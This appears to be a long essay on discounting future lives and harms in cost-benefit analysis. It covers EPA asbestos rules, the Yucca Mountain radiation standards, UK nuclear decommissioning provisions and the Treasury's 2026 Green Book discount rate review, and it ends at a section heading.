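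The EPA's discount rate was a smaller flaw than its decision to stop counting at the year 2000 and list any lives saved after that as "unquantified benefits". At a 3% discount rate, a harm in 2030 would have had about 30% of the weight of the same harm in 1989, but the cut-off gave it none. The agency then cited those uncounted lives to defend its weakest measures, such as the ban on asbestos pipe, which would save about three lives by 2000 at a cost of $43–76 million each, and the Fifth Circuit refused to allow this. The EPA would have had a stronger case if it had counted the later decades and discounted them.

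The apples-to-apples argument proves less than the judges thought. Greaves, in *Discounting future health*, agrees that costs and benefits can't have different rates just because they are costs and benefits, since whether something counts as a cost or a benefit depends on the starting point. But health and money are different goods, so they can have different rates. If rice is scarce now and will be plentiful in ten years, while the supply of beans grows slowly, rice deserves a higher discount rate than beans. Health keeps its value as people get richer, which is why the UK Treasury gives it a lower rate.

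Greaves still discounts health for other reasons. A healthy worker produces things others can use, and it helps to have them sooner. Doctors may also find a cure before the harm arrives. A mesothelioma that kills today might be treatable in 2056, in which case preventing the exposure saves less than it appears to. She accepts that an analyst could forecast such effects directly, but doubts that many will. She also notes that when health economists count an early death, they usually discount each lost year from the date when the person would have lived it. At 5%, a death today that takes away sixty healthy years therefore counts as a loss of nineteen. The prospect of a cure can't justify this, because a later cure can't help someone who has already died.

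### The case for waiting forever

*Discounting of Life-Saving and Other Nonmonetary Effects* (Keeler and Cretin, 1983) gives the best-known argument for discounting lives at the same rate as money. Suppose a health fund can save 10 lives today, and the cost per life never changes. If the fund instead invests the money at 3% a year for thirty years, it can save about 24. The table shows how many lives the fund can save after different waits, and the equivalent number of lives today at three discount rates for lives.

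| Wait | Lives saved | Counted at 0% | Counted at 1% | Counted at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 years | 24 | 24 | 18 | 10 |
| 60 years | 59 | 59 | 32 | 10 |
| 100 years | 192 | 192 | 71 | 10 |

If lives are not discounted, waiting thirty years is better than acting now, waiting sixty is better still, and the fund never saves anybody. The same happens if lives are discounted at less than 3%. The fund's manager stops preferring delay only when lives and money are discounted at the same rate. So refusing to discount lives seems to let everyone die, even though it looks like a way of respecting future people.

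Some critics dismiss the argument because no government would let people die year after year while a fund grew. Sunstein and Rowell rightly answer that an unacceptable result doesn't show that the reasoning is wrong. But the argument depends on several assumptions, and most of them fail for asbestos.

It assumes that saving a life does not get much more expensive. If the fund earns i a year, the cost of saving a life rises by k a year, and lives are discounted at d, then each year of delay multiplies the discounted number of lives the fund can save by (1 + i) / ((1 + k)(1 + d)). Waiting is therefore better only if i is greater than roughly k + d. If the fund earns 3% and lives are not discounted, a 2% yearly rise in costs cuts the 24 lives to 13, and a 4% rise cuts them to 7.5, fewer than the fund could save today.

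Greaves gives a good reason to expect the cost of saving a life to rise. A richer society will pay more to save a life, so it will already be funding any treatment that is good value today. Money invested now for the patients of 2056 will therefore buy the next treatment on the list, which saves fewer lives per dollar.

The argument also depends on a fund, but the EPA never had $450 million to invest, because an asbestos ban imposes its cost on manufacturers and their customers. If the EPA delays the ban, the firms keep the money and spend it as they like. A later ban also can't make up for an earlier one, because a rule that starts in 2056 does nothing for people who breathed in the fibres in 2026, and more buildings will contain asbestos by then.

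Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020), in *To Discount or Not to Discount?*, offer a different solution for programmes that cost the same and save the same number of lives whenever they start. They discount money at 3% and years of life at 1%, so the money value of a year of life rises by about 2% a year. Suppose a programme costs 100 and saves lives worth 150. Delaying it for a year saves 3% of the cost, or 3, and loses 1% of the benefit, or 1.5, so waiting is better. After 35 years the lives are worth 300, and another year's delay would lose as much as it saves. A programme whose benefits are already more than three times its costs should start at once.

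This works for a ban, which has a fixed size, but not for a fund that can save more people as it grows. For such a fund, the table shows that a 1% rate still favours waiting, so the reason to act now has to come from rising costs. It also fails at a rate of zero, because delaying the benefit then loses nothing. Fleurbaey and Zuber reply that a society which kept postponing its health programmes would get sicker, its needs would become more urgent, and it would have reason to raise the rate. That seems right, but it means the rate cannot be fixed at zero.

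Disease eradication raises a related puzzle. If a disease would otherwise kill people every year forever, and lives are not discounted, then any programme with some chance of ending it has an infinite expected benefit. That would justify spending the whole health budget on it, whatever happened to today's patients. Fleurbaey and Zuber answer that the last dollar spent on eradication usually only brings success a little closer, so it saves a finite number of lives, which should be compared with the number it would save in a clinic today. The Global Burden of Disease study, which measures the years of health that each disease costs the world, cut its discount rate from 3% to zero in its 2010 edition. Fleurbaey and Zuber think this an improvement but would also test a low positive rate, roughly equal to the growth in life expectancy, which averaged about 0.7% a year over the last century.

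Health economists have come to a similar view about when health and money should be discounted at different rates. In *Discounting and the Evaluation of Health Care Programs*, Paulden, Galvanni and colleagues describe a 2011 paper written jointly by two groups that had argued over this for years. If new spending comes from taxpayers rather than from a fixed health budget, health should have a lower rate than money exactly when the monetary value of health is rising. If the budget is fixed, the answer depends on whether the cost of the least efficient treatment it still funds is changing. The Keeler–Cretin argument therefore does not establish that the rates must be equal, but it does rule out a zero rate for lives wherever money can be saved indefinitely and the cost of saving a life stays the same.

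### Living workers and people not yet born

Someone who works with asbestos today and dies of it in 2056 is already alive, but someone who dies of asbestos in 2106 probably hasn't been born. In *Discounting and the Evaluation of Life-Saving Programs*, Cropper and Portney separate two steps in discounting the death of someone not yet born: discounting the risk back to the start of that person's life, and then discounting from that date back to the present. The legal scholar Richard Revesz argued in 1999 that only the first step is well justified.

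Revesz argues that the main reason for discounting money does not apply to lives, because nobody can invest a human life and collect two later. But living people do prefer an illness in twenty years to the same illness now. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated that preference at about 2% a year in one study. Revesz would respect it by discounting delayed illness, at a rate that may well be below the market rate. Like Parfit, he finds no such justification for discounting harm to later generations.

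Sunstein and Rowell think both sides of this debate have missed that regulators' calculations use sums of money rather than lives. Regulators use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. If workers will pay $600 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk, the value is $6 million. For a risk that lies decades ahead, regulators can ask what people would pay today to avoid it, and the answer already includes any discounting those people do. For a risk that later people will face, regulators can estimate what those people will pay at the time and discount that sum, since everyone agrees that future money should be discounted.

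Suppose a city can pay this year to remove asbestos from its schools. This would spare each of 10,000 maintenance workers a 1-in-10,000 risk of fatal cancer thirty years from now. It would also protect 10,000 people not yet born, who would do the same work fifty years from now and face the same risk thirty years after that. The city would prevent one expected death in each group.

For the living workers, the two approaches give the same answer. If a worker would pay $600 to remove an immediate risk and discounts her own future illness at 2% a year, she would pay $331 to remove the asbestos risk, so the death is valued at $3.31 million. Revesz reaches this value by discounting the harm at the worker's rate, and Sunstein and Rowell reach it by asking what she would pay.

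On Revesz's reasoning, a death among the unborn workers also counts as $3.31 million, because their date of birth is no reason to care less. Sunstein and Rowell would instead ask what those workers will pay to avoid the risk in fifty years. If incomes grow by 1.5% a year and the payment keeps pace, each will pay $697, or $6.97 million in total. Discounted at 3% a year for fifty years, that is worth $1.59 million today. The total benefit of clearing the schools is then $6.6 million on Revesz's approach and $4.9 million on Sunstein and Rowell's, so a clearance costing $6 million would be justified only on Revesz's.

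If the city invests the $1.59 million at 3% and leaves it alone, it will grow to $6.97 million by the time the later workers need it, which is what they would have paid to be rid of the risk. This is why Sunstein and Rowell think that refusing to discount can harm future people. A city that treated the $6.97 million as today's money would be willing to spend that much now to protect 10,000 later workers, when the same sum, invested, would grow to more than $30 million and could protect over four times as many.

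But usually nobody makes the investment. When a living worker says she would pay $331, she is choosing between her own money now and her own safety later. Nobody makes that choice for two people born fifty years apart, where one keeps the money and the other gets cancer. Sunstein and Rowell accept that it is far from clear that the savings will go to later generations, and that discounting can lead to decisions that wrong posterity. They want to keep discounting and treat what the present owes later generations as a separate question.

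The claim that only money is discounted is correct, but it settles the matter only for living people. For the unborn, the city should use the lower figure only if it actually sets aside the $1.59 million. Otherwise, it should treat their protection as a duty and look for the cheapest way to provide it, which may be to seal the asbestos now and remove it in 2070.

Surveys can't settle how much weight unborn people's lives should get. Sunstein and Rowell describe an influential study by Maureen Cropper and colleagues in which people valued saving one life today as much as saving 45 lives in a hundred years, which implies an annual discount rate of about 3.9%. But when another researcher asked people to compare one death from pollution next year with one in a hundred years, most said they were equally bad, which implies a rate of zero.

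### What American agencies do now

Federal practice has been inconsistent. The OMB recommended 10% in the 1980s and 7% from 1992. Sunstein and Rowell report that the EPA used 10% for a rule on locomotive emissions, 7% for drinking water and 3% for lead paint. The EPA's main estimate for arsenic in drinking water, in 2001, did not discount for the delay between exposure and cancer. Revesz's argument implies that this was a mistake, since many of the people at risk were already alive.

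In 2003 the OMB told agencies to report results at both 3% and 7%, and to discount health at the same rate as money. The 3% stands for the rate at which consumers trade present for future spending, and the 7% for the pre-tax return on private capital. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced both with a rate of 2%, based on recent yields on government debt, and lower rates for the distant future. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the OMB to withdraw the new guidance and restore the 2003 version.

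The table applies all three rates to one death valued at $6 million, leaving out any growth in what people will pay.

| Death occurs in | at 2% | at 3% | at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | $3.3 million | $2.5 million | $790,000 |
| 80 years | $1.2 million | $560,000 | $27,000 |

According to a Mercatus Center table, 10,000 lives a century from now count as 520 today at a 3% discount rate and 12 at 7%. The 7% rate is hard to defend for lives because it measures what society loses when a rule takes money away from private investment. That loss is a cost of the rule, so the analyst can add it to the costs directly. Discounting everything at 7% instead shrinks the value of avoiding deaths, even if the firms would never have invested the money.

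The 2003 guidance also allows agencies to use lower rates for effects on later generations. In *Rational Discounting for Regulatory Analysis*, Viscusi argues that this is a mistake and that one riskless rate of return should apply to everyone, because special rates for later generations produce inconsistent decisions. His objection has some merit, since a rule often protects both living and unborn people and the analyst must decide where to separate them. But a single rate avoids that problem only by treating a worker's choice about her own old age as if it were also a choice about someone else's life.

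Courts have mostly asked agencies to explain their discount rates, not chosen rates for them. In 1985, a federal appeals court rejected the Department of Energy's 10% rate because the department had not properly justified it. In *G. B. v. EPA*, eighteen minors argued that discounting itself is unconstitutional. They claimed that when the EPA discounts in climate rules, it favours present consumption over future consumption, and so adults over children, and that this leads to weaker rules and more warming.

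The Ninth Circuit dismissed the case in April 2026 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Ninth Circuit Dismisses Kids Climate Case Against Discounting in Cost-Benefit Analysis*. They failed all three requirements for standing: their claim of discrimination did not amount to a legal injury, they could not trace their environmental harms to the discount rate, and a ruling in their favour was unlikely to fix those harms. The court did not decide whether discounting is constitutional, and it gave the plaintiffs no further chance to amend their complaint. All eighteen are alive, so even on Revesz's view some discounting of the harms they will suffer is defensible, while the people with the stronger objection are not yet born and cannot sue.

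## Nuclear waste: duties that last thousands of years

Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years, so nearly all the people it could harm are not yet born. Discounting gives them almost no weight. At 3% a year, eight billion deaths 772 years from now count for less than one death today. *Deciding for the Future* (1997), a National Academy of Public Administration report for the US Department of Energy, observed that discounting can reduce the present value of the whole earth to almost nothing within several hundred years.

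American regulators limit the radiation dose that buried waste may give anyone, now or in the distant future, while the British government records the cost of cleaning up its old nuclear sites as a sum discounted to the present.

### A dose limit for a million years

In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, as the only site to be studied for burying the country's spent nuclear fuel. In 1992 it told the EPA to set safety standards for the site that were "based upon and consistent with" the advice of the National Academy of Sciences. The EPA's first standards, in 2001, limited the radiation dose to 15 millirem a year for 10,000 years after the site closed. (The average American receives about 300 millirem a year from natural sources.) The limit protects a hypothetical person who lives as people in the nearby town of Amargosa Valley do today. The Department of Energy also had to forecast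 doses after 10,000 years, but no limit applied to them.

This cut-off left out what may be the most dangerous period. The National Academy of Sciences had warned that some important exposures might not happen for several hundred thousand years, and it found no scientific reason to stop at 10,000. It recommended assessing the site at the time of greatest risk, within the period of about a million years for which it considered the geology predictable. Nevada and an environmental group sued. In 2004 a federal appeals court struck down the cut-off because the EPA had departed from the Academy's advice, but it did not decide whether 15 millirem was safe enough.

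The table shows how the limits changed, in millirem a year. The final version comes from the EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008).

| | First 10,000 years | 10,000 to 1 million years | Forecast compared with the later limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 rule | 15 | No limit | None |
| 2005 proposal | 15 | 350 | Median |
| 2008 rule | 15 | 100 | Mean |

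In *EPA's Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain*, Gitlin (2008) describes the standard for the repository, which has never opened, as the federal government's first attempt to regulate public health up to a million years ahead. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the licensing agency, adopted the standard's limits in *Implementation of a Dose Standard After 10,000 Years* (2009), which also specifies how much water the forecasts must assume will seep down through the mountain as the climate changes.

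The proposed limit of 350 millirem was the difference between natural radiation in Amargosa Valley and in Colorado. Under that limit, people in the valley would receive no more radiation than people in Colorado do today, even if the waste leaked. Many commenters objected that natural radiation levels don't show how much an engineered site may safely release. The EPA also found it hard to estimate exposure to radon, a natural radioactive gas, partly because about 90% of the valley's residents live in mobile homes. It chose 100 millirem because international bodies already recommend that limit for the public.

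The change from median to mean matters too. Suppose nine out of ten simulations forecast a dose of 10 millirem and the tenth forecasts 2,000. The median of 10 passes the 100-millirem test, but the mean is 209, which fails. The mean is the better choice because a safety limit is largely meant to guard against unlikely bad outcomes. The EPA had first preferred the median because a few extreme simulations can dominate the mean.

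Allowing a higher dose after 10,000 years looks like a form of discounting, but if so, the rate is tiny. A limit that rises from 15 to 100 over 10,000 years corresponds to a discount rate of about 0.02% a year. After that the rate is zero, because the limit is the same in year 900,000 as in year 11,000. At an ordinary 1% rate, a harm 10,000 years from now would have only about 1/10⁴³ of the weight of the same harm today.

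The EPA justified the higher limit by uncertainty, not time preference. In a simplified model of the site, the gap between the low and high dose estimates grew about a hundredfold between year 10,000 and the time of the highest dose. The agency argued that no one can reliably distinguish 15 millirem from 100 with forecasts this rough. That is a reason to report a wide range of doses, but it doesn't make a higher dose more acceptable. The EPA also argued that the higher limit gives distant people protection that countries consider adequate today. But 100 millirem is today's overall limit for the public, and the EPA would not let a single repository expose people to that much in the next 10,000 years. So people after that get less protection, though far more than any normal discount rate would give them.

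Even this standard stops after a million years, because forecasts of the site eventually become worthless. The nearest important fault moves about 0.02 mm a year, which adds up to 20 cm in 10,000 years but 20 metres in a million. This is a better reason for a cutoff than the EPA had when it stopped counting asbestos deaths at the year 2000.

A fixed limit's main weakness is that it ignores cost. With a limit of 100 millirem, a builder must fix a design that would give people 101, even if this costs billions, but does not have to spend a few thousand dollars to halve a dose of 99. Swedish guidelines quoted by the EPA suggest a way to deal with the second problem. They ask for forecasts as far into the future as the results can help improve the repository, up to a million years. A regulator could combine the two approaches by setting a maximum dose and also requiring any cheap improvement that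 would reduce the dose further.

### The bill for old nuclear sites

The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA) is the public body that cleans up Britain's oldest nuclear sites, including Sellafield, and its work will take more than a century. The government's accounts include a provision for this work, which is an estimate of its future cost, discounted to today. According to the National Audit Office, which audits those accounts, the responsible department's nuclear provisions came to £110.1 billion in March 2025, up from £105.3 billion a year earlier. They include the NDA's sites and several others.

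A provision can rise or fall even if the work stays the same. The Treasury sets separate discount rates for provisions, based on government debt yields, and revises them as yields change. The £4.8 billion rise may therefore reflect a combination of new cost estimates, inflation, completed work and a different discount rate. To see how much the rate alone can matter, suppose a clean-up costs £1 billion a year, after inflation, for 120 years.

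| Discount rate | Provision |
|---|---|
| −0.5% | £165 billion |
| 0% | £120 billion |
| 1% | £70 billion |
| 2% | £45 billion |
| 3% | £32 billion |

If the discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, the provision rises by about £10 billion, or 22%, even though the amount of waste is the same. At a negative rate, the provision is larger than the total the government will spend on the clean-up. This can happen, since real yields on British government debt have been negative before. The undiscounted costs for each year show whether the clean-up is getting more expensive. Freeman and Groom recommend publishing these yearly costs whenever the government appraises a project that affects several generations, so that people can discuss fairness separately from present value.

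Discounting also makes delay look attractive. At 2%, putting off a £1 billion dismantling job for 85 years cuts its present value to £186 million. Some delay does lower the radiation dose to workers, and the analyst can count that as a benefit. Cobalt-60, one of the main sources of that dose in old reactors, loses half its radioactivity every 5.3 years, so only about a thousandth is left after 53 years. But the £814 million saving is real only if somebody invests £186 million now and earns 2% a year until the work is done.

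### Setting the money aside

Suppose a leak from a waste store will cause £1 billion of damage in 100 years, and preventing it would cost £200 million now. A fund of £138 million today would grow to £1 billion by then at a 2% return, and £52 million would be enough at 3%. It therefore seems better to let the leak happen and leave the victims a fund, which would compensate them fully and save people today at least £62 million. But a fund discharges the duty only if people actually save the money, it earns the expected return, and it reaches the people who were harmed.

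Most governments don't save the money. A provision is only an entry in the accounts, and taxpayers pay for most of the NDA's work each year. Britain does have a fund for eight of its nuclear power stations. The Nuclear Liabilities Fund's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025* (2025) shows assets of about £20.7 billion in March 2025, after payments of £2.4 billion since the fund began. But about £16 billion is in the National Loans Fund, the account through which the government borrows and lends. When the Nuclear Liabilities Fund withdraws that money, future governments will have to raise it through taxes or new borrowing. Later taxpayers gain only if the government used the money to build something lasting or to borrow less elsewhere.

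The return may also fall short. If people set aside £52 million because they expect 3% and the fund earns 2%, it will hold £377 million when the £1 billion falls due. A shortfall can also arise if clean-up costs rise faster than other prices. If they rise 1% a year faster, the £1 billion bill becomes £2.7 billion, and the £138 million fund covers only 37% of it. The part of the Nuclear Liabilities Fund invested outside the National Loans Fund grew by 6.9% a year over ten years, but that is weak evidence of what it will earn over the next ninety. The people who bear a shortfall are the ones the fund was supposed to protect, so its managers should plan for a low return. At 1%, the £1 billion bill requires £370 million today, and preventing the leak for £200 million is then cheaper.

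Getting the money to the victims is even harder. The Nuclear Liabilities Fund exists to pay for decommissioning on behalf of British taxpayers, not to compensate a farmer whose well becomes contaminated in 2126. Before she could be paid, someone would have to know that the waste caused the damage, and a court or government would have to order payment. If she gets cancer, it may be impossible to tell whether the leak caused it. Money can replace a well, but it can't compensate her for her death, and she never agreed to the exchange. The fund should therefore pay to prevent harms that are likely to kill people.

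A fund is a reasonable way to pay for dismantling a reactor within a century or so, but it can't cover harm from buried waste 10,000 years from now. Even at 1% interest a year, one pound invested for that long would grow to more than 10⁴³ pounds, which no economy could pay.

### Why the discount rate should fall over time

Nobody knows what investments will earn over the next hundred years, let alone three hundred. In 1998 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman showed that this uncertainty is a reason to use a lower discount rate for more distant years. A rate that falls in this way is called a declining discount rate.

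Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, and whichever it is will hold forever. It is tempting to take the average, 4%. But the analyst wants the expected present value, so she has to average the present values and not the rates:

expected present value of £1 = ½ × 1/1.01^t + ½ × 1/1.07^t

She can then find the single rate that gives the same answer, which economists call the certainty-equivalent rate. The table shows this calculation for £1 billion of damage.

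| Years from now | Value at 1% | Value at 7% | Average value | Certainty-equivalent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £905m | £508m | £707m | 3.5% |
| 50 | £608m | £34m | £321m | 2.3% |
| 100 | £370m | £1.2m | £185m | 1.7% |
| 300 | £51m | £1.53 | £25m | 1.2% |

At 7%, damage in the distant future is worth almost nothing today, so nearly all of the average present value comes from the 1% case. For damage in 300 years, the average is close to half the value at 1%. Halving the value has less effect on the annual rate over a longer period, so the certainty-equivalent rate gets closer to 1%. Using the average rate of 4% instead would value the damage in 300 years at about £7,800, less than a three-thousandth of £25 million.

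The certainty-equivalent rate falls over time only if rates are persistent, so that a low rate, once it arrives, may last for generations. If the rate were 1% or 7% at random each year, high-rate and low-rate years would mostly cancel out, and the certainty-equivalent rate would stay at about 3.9% forever.

In 2004 the French economist Christian Gollier pointed out that the same reasoning seems to give the opposite answer when applied to future values. A pound invested for 100 years grows to £2.70 at 1% and to £868 at 7%, so its expected future value is £435. That equals a return of 6.3% a year, which rises to 6.8% over 300 years. On this calculation, the discount rate should rise towards the highest possible rate.

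The two methods can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a barrier costs £100 million and prevents £1 billion of damage 100 years from now. Under Weitzman's method, the benefit is worth £185 million today, so the government should build the barrier. Gollier's method compares the £1 billion with what the £100 million would grow to if invested, an expected £43.5 billion, so the government should invest the money instead.

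The solution is that an extra pound is worth less in the richer future. If investments earn 7% for a century, people in 2126 will be extremely rich, so an extra pound will mean little to them. They will be much poorer if investments earn 1%. Nearly all of the £435 in Gollier's calculation comes from the 7% case, where the money does the least good.

The size of this effect follows from how people save. Write u for the welfare that one more pound brings today and v for the welfare it brings in year t. Sensible savers keep saving until spending a pound now and investing it bring the same welfare, so in each case:

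u = v × (1 + r)^t

If u is about the same whichever rate turns out to be right, a pound in 100 years must be worth 321 times less at 7% than at 1%, because £1 grows to £868 at 7% but only £2.70 at 1%. Weighting the two futures this way means an investment must turn £1 into an expected £5.39, rather than £435, to match the alternative. That is growth of 1.7% a year, the same as Weitzman's rate.

Gollier and Weitzman concluded in a joint 2010 paper that, with the right weights, both methods give the same rate, which falls towards the lowest possible one. Weitzman's original figures require u not to depend on the rate, which is true exactly when μ = 1. Gollier's original figures require v to be the same in both futures, as if people who had been getting richer at 7% for a century needed money as much as people who had not.

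The same result applies to rates based on growth. If δ = 0.5%, μ = 1.25, and consumption will grow forever at either 0.5% or 2.5%, with equal chances, the Ramsey rule gives discount rates of about 1.1% and 3.6%. The average of these is 2.4%, but the certainty-equivalent rate is 1.7% for a benefit in 100 years and 1.4% for one in 300. The possibility that later people will be hardly richer than us lowers the rate.

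How quickly the rate should fall depends on how long changes in growth persist, and evidence on this is limited. Freeman and Groom examined British consumption from 1830 to 2025 and found that ordinary ups and downs were too brief to lower the rate much. The rate fell substantially only when they allowed for the possibility that growth moves to a lower level and stays there. On that basis, they estimate that the risk-free rate should fall by about 0.75 percentage points over 100 years and very little after that.

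A falling schedule can also lead a government to cancel work that an earlier one approved, even when the evidence hasn't changed. Suppose the official rate is 3% for the first thirty years and 1% after that. In 2026, a government plans to spend £100 million in 2056 on sealing a store, which will prevent £200 million of damage in 2096. All forty years between the cost and the benefit fall in the 1% period, so the benefit, discounted to 2056, is worth £134 million and the plan passes. In 2056, a new government restarts the schedule from its own date, finds that the benefit is worth only £75 million, and cancels the work. This is sensible if the government has since learned that growth will be high, but if it has learned nothing, the restarted schedule is the only reason for the change. A government that wants to keep a long-term promise should therefore record why its rate falls, and change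 the plan only when the evidence changes.

### Beyond 125 years

Declining rates help most with harms one to three centuries away. They do little for people who live ten thousand years from now, unless the rate falls all the way to zero. Weitzman suggested such a schedule in 1999, with a rate of 3–4% for the first 25 years, 2% for the next 50, 1% until year 300 and 0% after that. All harm after year 300 then has the same weight, about 1.7%.

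Freeman and Groom don't extend their schedule of discount rates to thousands of years. They recommend that the UK Treasury replace standard rates with an explicit welfare analysis after 125 years, and they recommend the same for nuclear decommissioning. Their main reason is that small errors in the rate compound. Choosing 2.5% when the right rate is 2% almost halves the value of a benefit 125 years away and understates the value of one a thousand years away by a factor of 130. Such projects also depend heavily on δ, and their effects differ too much for a general schedule to capture. But if the Treasury keeps using discount rates for nuclear decommissioning, Freeman and Groom see no good reason to set special ones.

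An explicit welfare analysis of a waste store would start with the options, such as dismantling it now, guarding it for a century or burying the waste. For each option, the analyst would forecast costs, radiation doses and incomes for different generations under several possible futures, then compare the resulting welfare to show who gains and who loses. Freeman and Groom also suggest valuing flexibility directly where a decision can't be reversed. For example, a repository that stays open for its first hundred years lets later engineers remove the waste if they find a better way to store it.

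But welfare analysis still requires a decision about how much later people count. With Freeman and Groom's δ of 0.5%, a person's welfare in a thousand years counts 0.7% as much as welfare today, and in ten thousand years it counts for almost nothing. Almost any leak that far in the future would still be acceptable under this δ. To protect people living then, the government has to limit the harm it may leave them, as the EPA did, or set δ to zero.

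The National Academy of Public Administration tried to say what such people are owed. The Department of Energy had asked how to compare risks to people two to four generations away with risks to people 500 or 1,000 years away. The panel replied with four principles:

- Trustee: every generation has a duty to protect the interests of later ones.
- Sustainability: no generation should take away later people's chance of a quality of life comparable to its own.
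- Chain of obligation: each generation's main duty is to the living and the generations that come next, and "near-term concrete hazards have priority over long-term hypothetical hazards."
- Precaution: people should not do things that realistically threaten irreversible or catastrophic harm, unless there is a compelling need.

The panel meant governments to apply all four together, because they can conflict. The first two give people in the distant future a claim, but the third lets a government deal with present dangers first. A clean-up worker's known risk may count for more than a speculative risk to someone many generations from now. The fourth limits that preference when the distant harm would be very bad or permanent.

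The chain of obligation has some appeal because it doesn't require anyone to plan for 10,000 years. Each generation gives the next the money, skills and knowledge to manage the waste. But the panel admitted that this approach tends not to account for "time bombs", risks that pose no threat soon but will seriously harm people later. The chain can also break. Suppose a container will fail in 5,000 years, about 200 generations from now, and each generation has a 99% chance of passing on what the next one needs. The chance that the knowledge survives until then is only 13%. Similarly, the Nuclear Energy Agency, an international body, favours deep burial because future societies may neglect stores that need guarding.

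The rule about near-term hazards also confuses how soon a hazard might occur with how likely it is. A hazard can be distant in time but nearly certain, like the corrosion of a metal container, or close but speculative. The panel would have done better to rank hazards by likelihood and severity.

The panel illustrated the principles with a 1957 disaster near Chelyabinsk in Russia, where a tank of liquid radioactive waste lost its cooling and exploded, contaminating more than 1,000 square kilometres and forcing about 10,000 people to leave. The panel concluded that a government choosing between keeping such waste in tanks and solidifying and burying it should give extra weight to any plausible risk of a similar accident in the far future, even if the tanks are much cheaper. It did not say how much extra weight, so an official with a tight budget could follow the advice and still keep the tanks.

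The panel also offered a simple order of priority for clean-up money. Risks to both present and future people come first, then risks only to present people, then risks only to future people. The panel warned that this ranking was too crude for real decisions. Used alone, the ranking would put a buried container that is safe for now behind every serious danger to people alive today. Each generation could do the same for the same reason, and the container would not reach the top of the list until it was about to leak.

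## Pandemic preparedness under the UK Treasury's 2026 rules

A pandemic could start next year, whereas a leak from buried waste may be thousands of years away. Preparing for a pandemic means funding laboratories, vaccine plants and stockpiles that may sit idle for decades, and nearly all the benefit comes in the few years when a pandemic occurs. British appraisals used to discount this spending at the same standard rate as spending on a bypass, which had been 3.5% since 2003.

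In December 2025 the government asked Mark Freeman of the University of York and Ben Groom of the University of Exeter to review that rate. They recommended 3% for most projects and 1.5% for social insurance projects, their term for public measures that bring the most benefit when society is doing badly. Pandemic preparedness was one of their main examples.

HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026) includes the government's formal reply, dated 28 October 2026. The Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the 3% rate in the Budget. According to the University of York (2026), ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years. Those totals don't show what ministers decided about the 1.5% rate or the rates for later years, so both are best treated as proposals.

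### From 3.5% to 3%

The table shows how the old rate and the recommended one are built up.

| | Old rate | Freeman and Groom |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference, δ | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Elasticity of marginal utility, μ | 1 | 1.25 |
| Consumption growth, g | 2% | 1.5% |
| Rare-disaster adjustment | None | −0.5% |
| Result of the formula | 2.5% | 1.875% |
| Risk-free rate | 2.5% | 2% |
| Additional term, L | 1% | 1% |
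| Standard rate | 3.5% | 3% |

The old growth figure was the average for 1949 to 1999. Freeman and Groom lowered it to 1.5%, roughly in line with official forecasts and the last fifty years of consumption data. They raised μ partly to match the Green Book's weights for people on different incomes. At μ = 1.25, an extra pound counts 2.4 times as much for someone with half another person's income. Slower growth takes 0.5 percentage points off the rate and the higher μ adds back 0.375, so together they lower it by only 0.125 points. Most of the fall comes from the rare-disaster adjustment.

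The Ramsey rule assumes that growth is steady and known. Suppose instead that consumption grows by 1.5% in ordinary years, but that each year there is a 1% chance of a disaster that makes everyone 28% poorer. With μ = 1.25, an extra pound in the disaster is worth 0.72^(−1.25), or about 1.5 times as much as in an ordinary year. The average worth of a pound that is certain to arrive next year, compared with its worth in an ordinary year, is then:

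0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1.5 = 1.005

The risk of disaster makes the safe pound 0.5% more valuable, which takes half a percentage point off the yearly discount rate. A family with an insecure income keeps more savings for the same reason. If the 1.5% is an average that already includes disaster years, the disaster has to make people about 44% poorer to have this effect. The adjustment is uncertain, and Freeman and Groom give a plausible range of −1% to zero.

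They didn't treat the formula's 1.875% as exact either. They compared it with survey answers, guidance from other countries and the real yields on British government debt, which in June 2026 were 1.7% at ten years, 2.2% at twenty and thirty, and 2.0% at forty. All of this pointed to about 2%. The research centre CETEx, in its *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book*, had urged the Treasury to keep a welfare-based rate instead of moving to a market-based one. The two approaches now give such similar risk-free rates that the choice between them makes little difference. It would matter again if real yields turned negative for a long period, which Freeman and Groom say should trigger an early review.

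Comparing the Treasury's 3% rate with ordinary bond yields can mislead, because those yields include compensation for inflation, which the Treasury's rate excludes. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, for example, the health economist Hayden Holmes contrasts the 3% rate with a five-year government bond yield of around 5%.

### What the catastrophe term was for

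The old 1% for catastrophic risk, L, combined the risks of human extinction, individual death and project obsolescence in unstated proportions.

This had a perverse effect on preparedness. If officials raised L because they were more worried about catastrophes, every future benefit would count for less, including the benefits of preventing catastrophes. That makes sense for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to benefit. But most pandemics leave nearly everyone alive and many of them poorer, and help is worth more to those people than in a normal year.

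Freeman and Groom keep the 1% but treat all of it as a premium for systematic risk. They reject Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind's older argument that a government can ignore the risk of its projects because it has so many of them. Having many projects protects taxpayers if one bridge costs more than expected, but not if all the bridges earn less in the same recession.

It is hard to say how large the premium should be. The standard economic model multiplies three numbers:

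premium = β × μ × σ²

Here β measures how strongly a project's benefits move with national consumption, and σ is the standard deviation of annual consumption growth. If β = 1, μ = 1.25 and σ = 2%, the premium is only 0.05%. Allowing for rare disasters raises Freeman and Groom's estimate to 0.3–0.5%, and they think 0.5% is defensible once all sources of systematic risk are included.

Financial market data imply a higher figure. Freeman and Groom put the extra return on British shares at about 5% a year and the beta of an average public project at 0.4–0.5. After allowing for the government's ability to bear risk more cheaply than private investors, they get a premium of 1.9%. Answers to their survey were closer to 1%, the figure they chose. This is a reasonable compromise, but another review could have chosen 0.5% or 1.5% from the same evidence.

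### Why the premium can be negative

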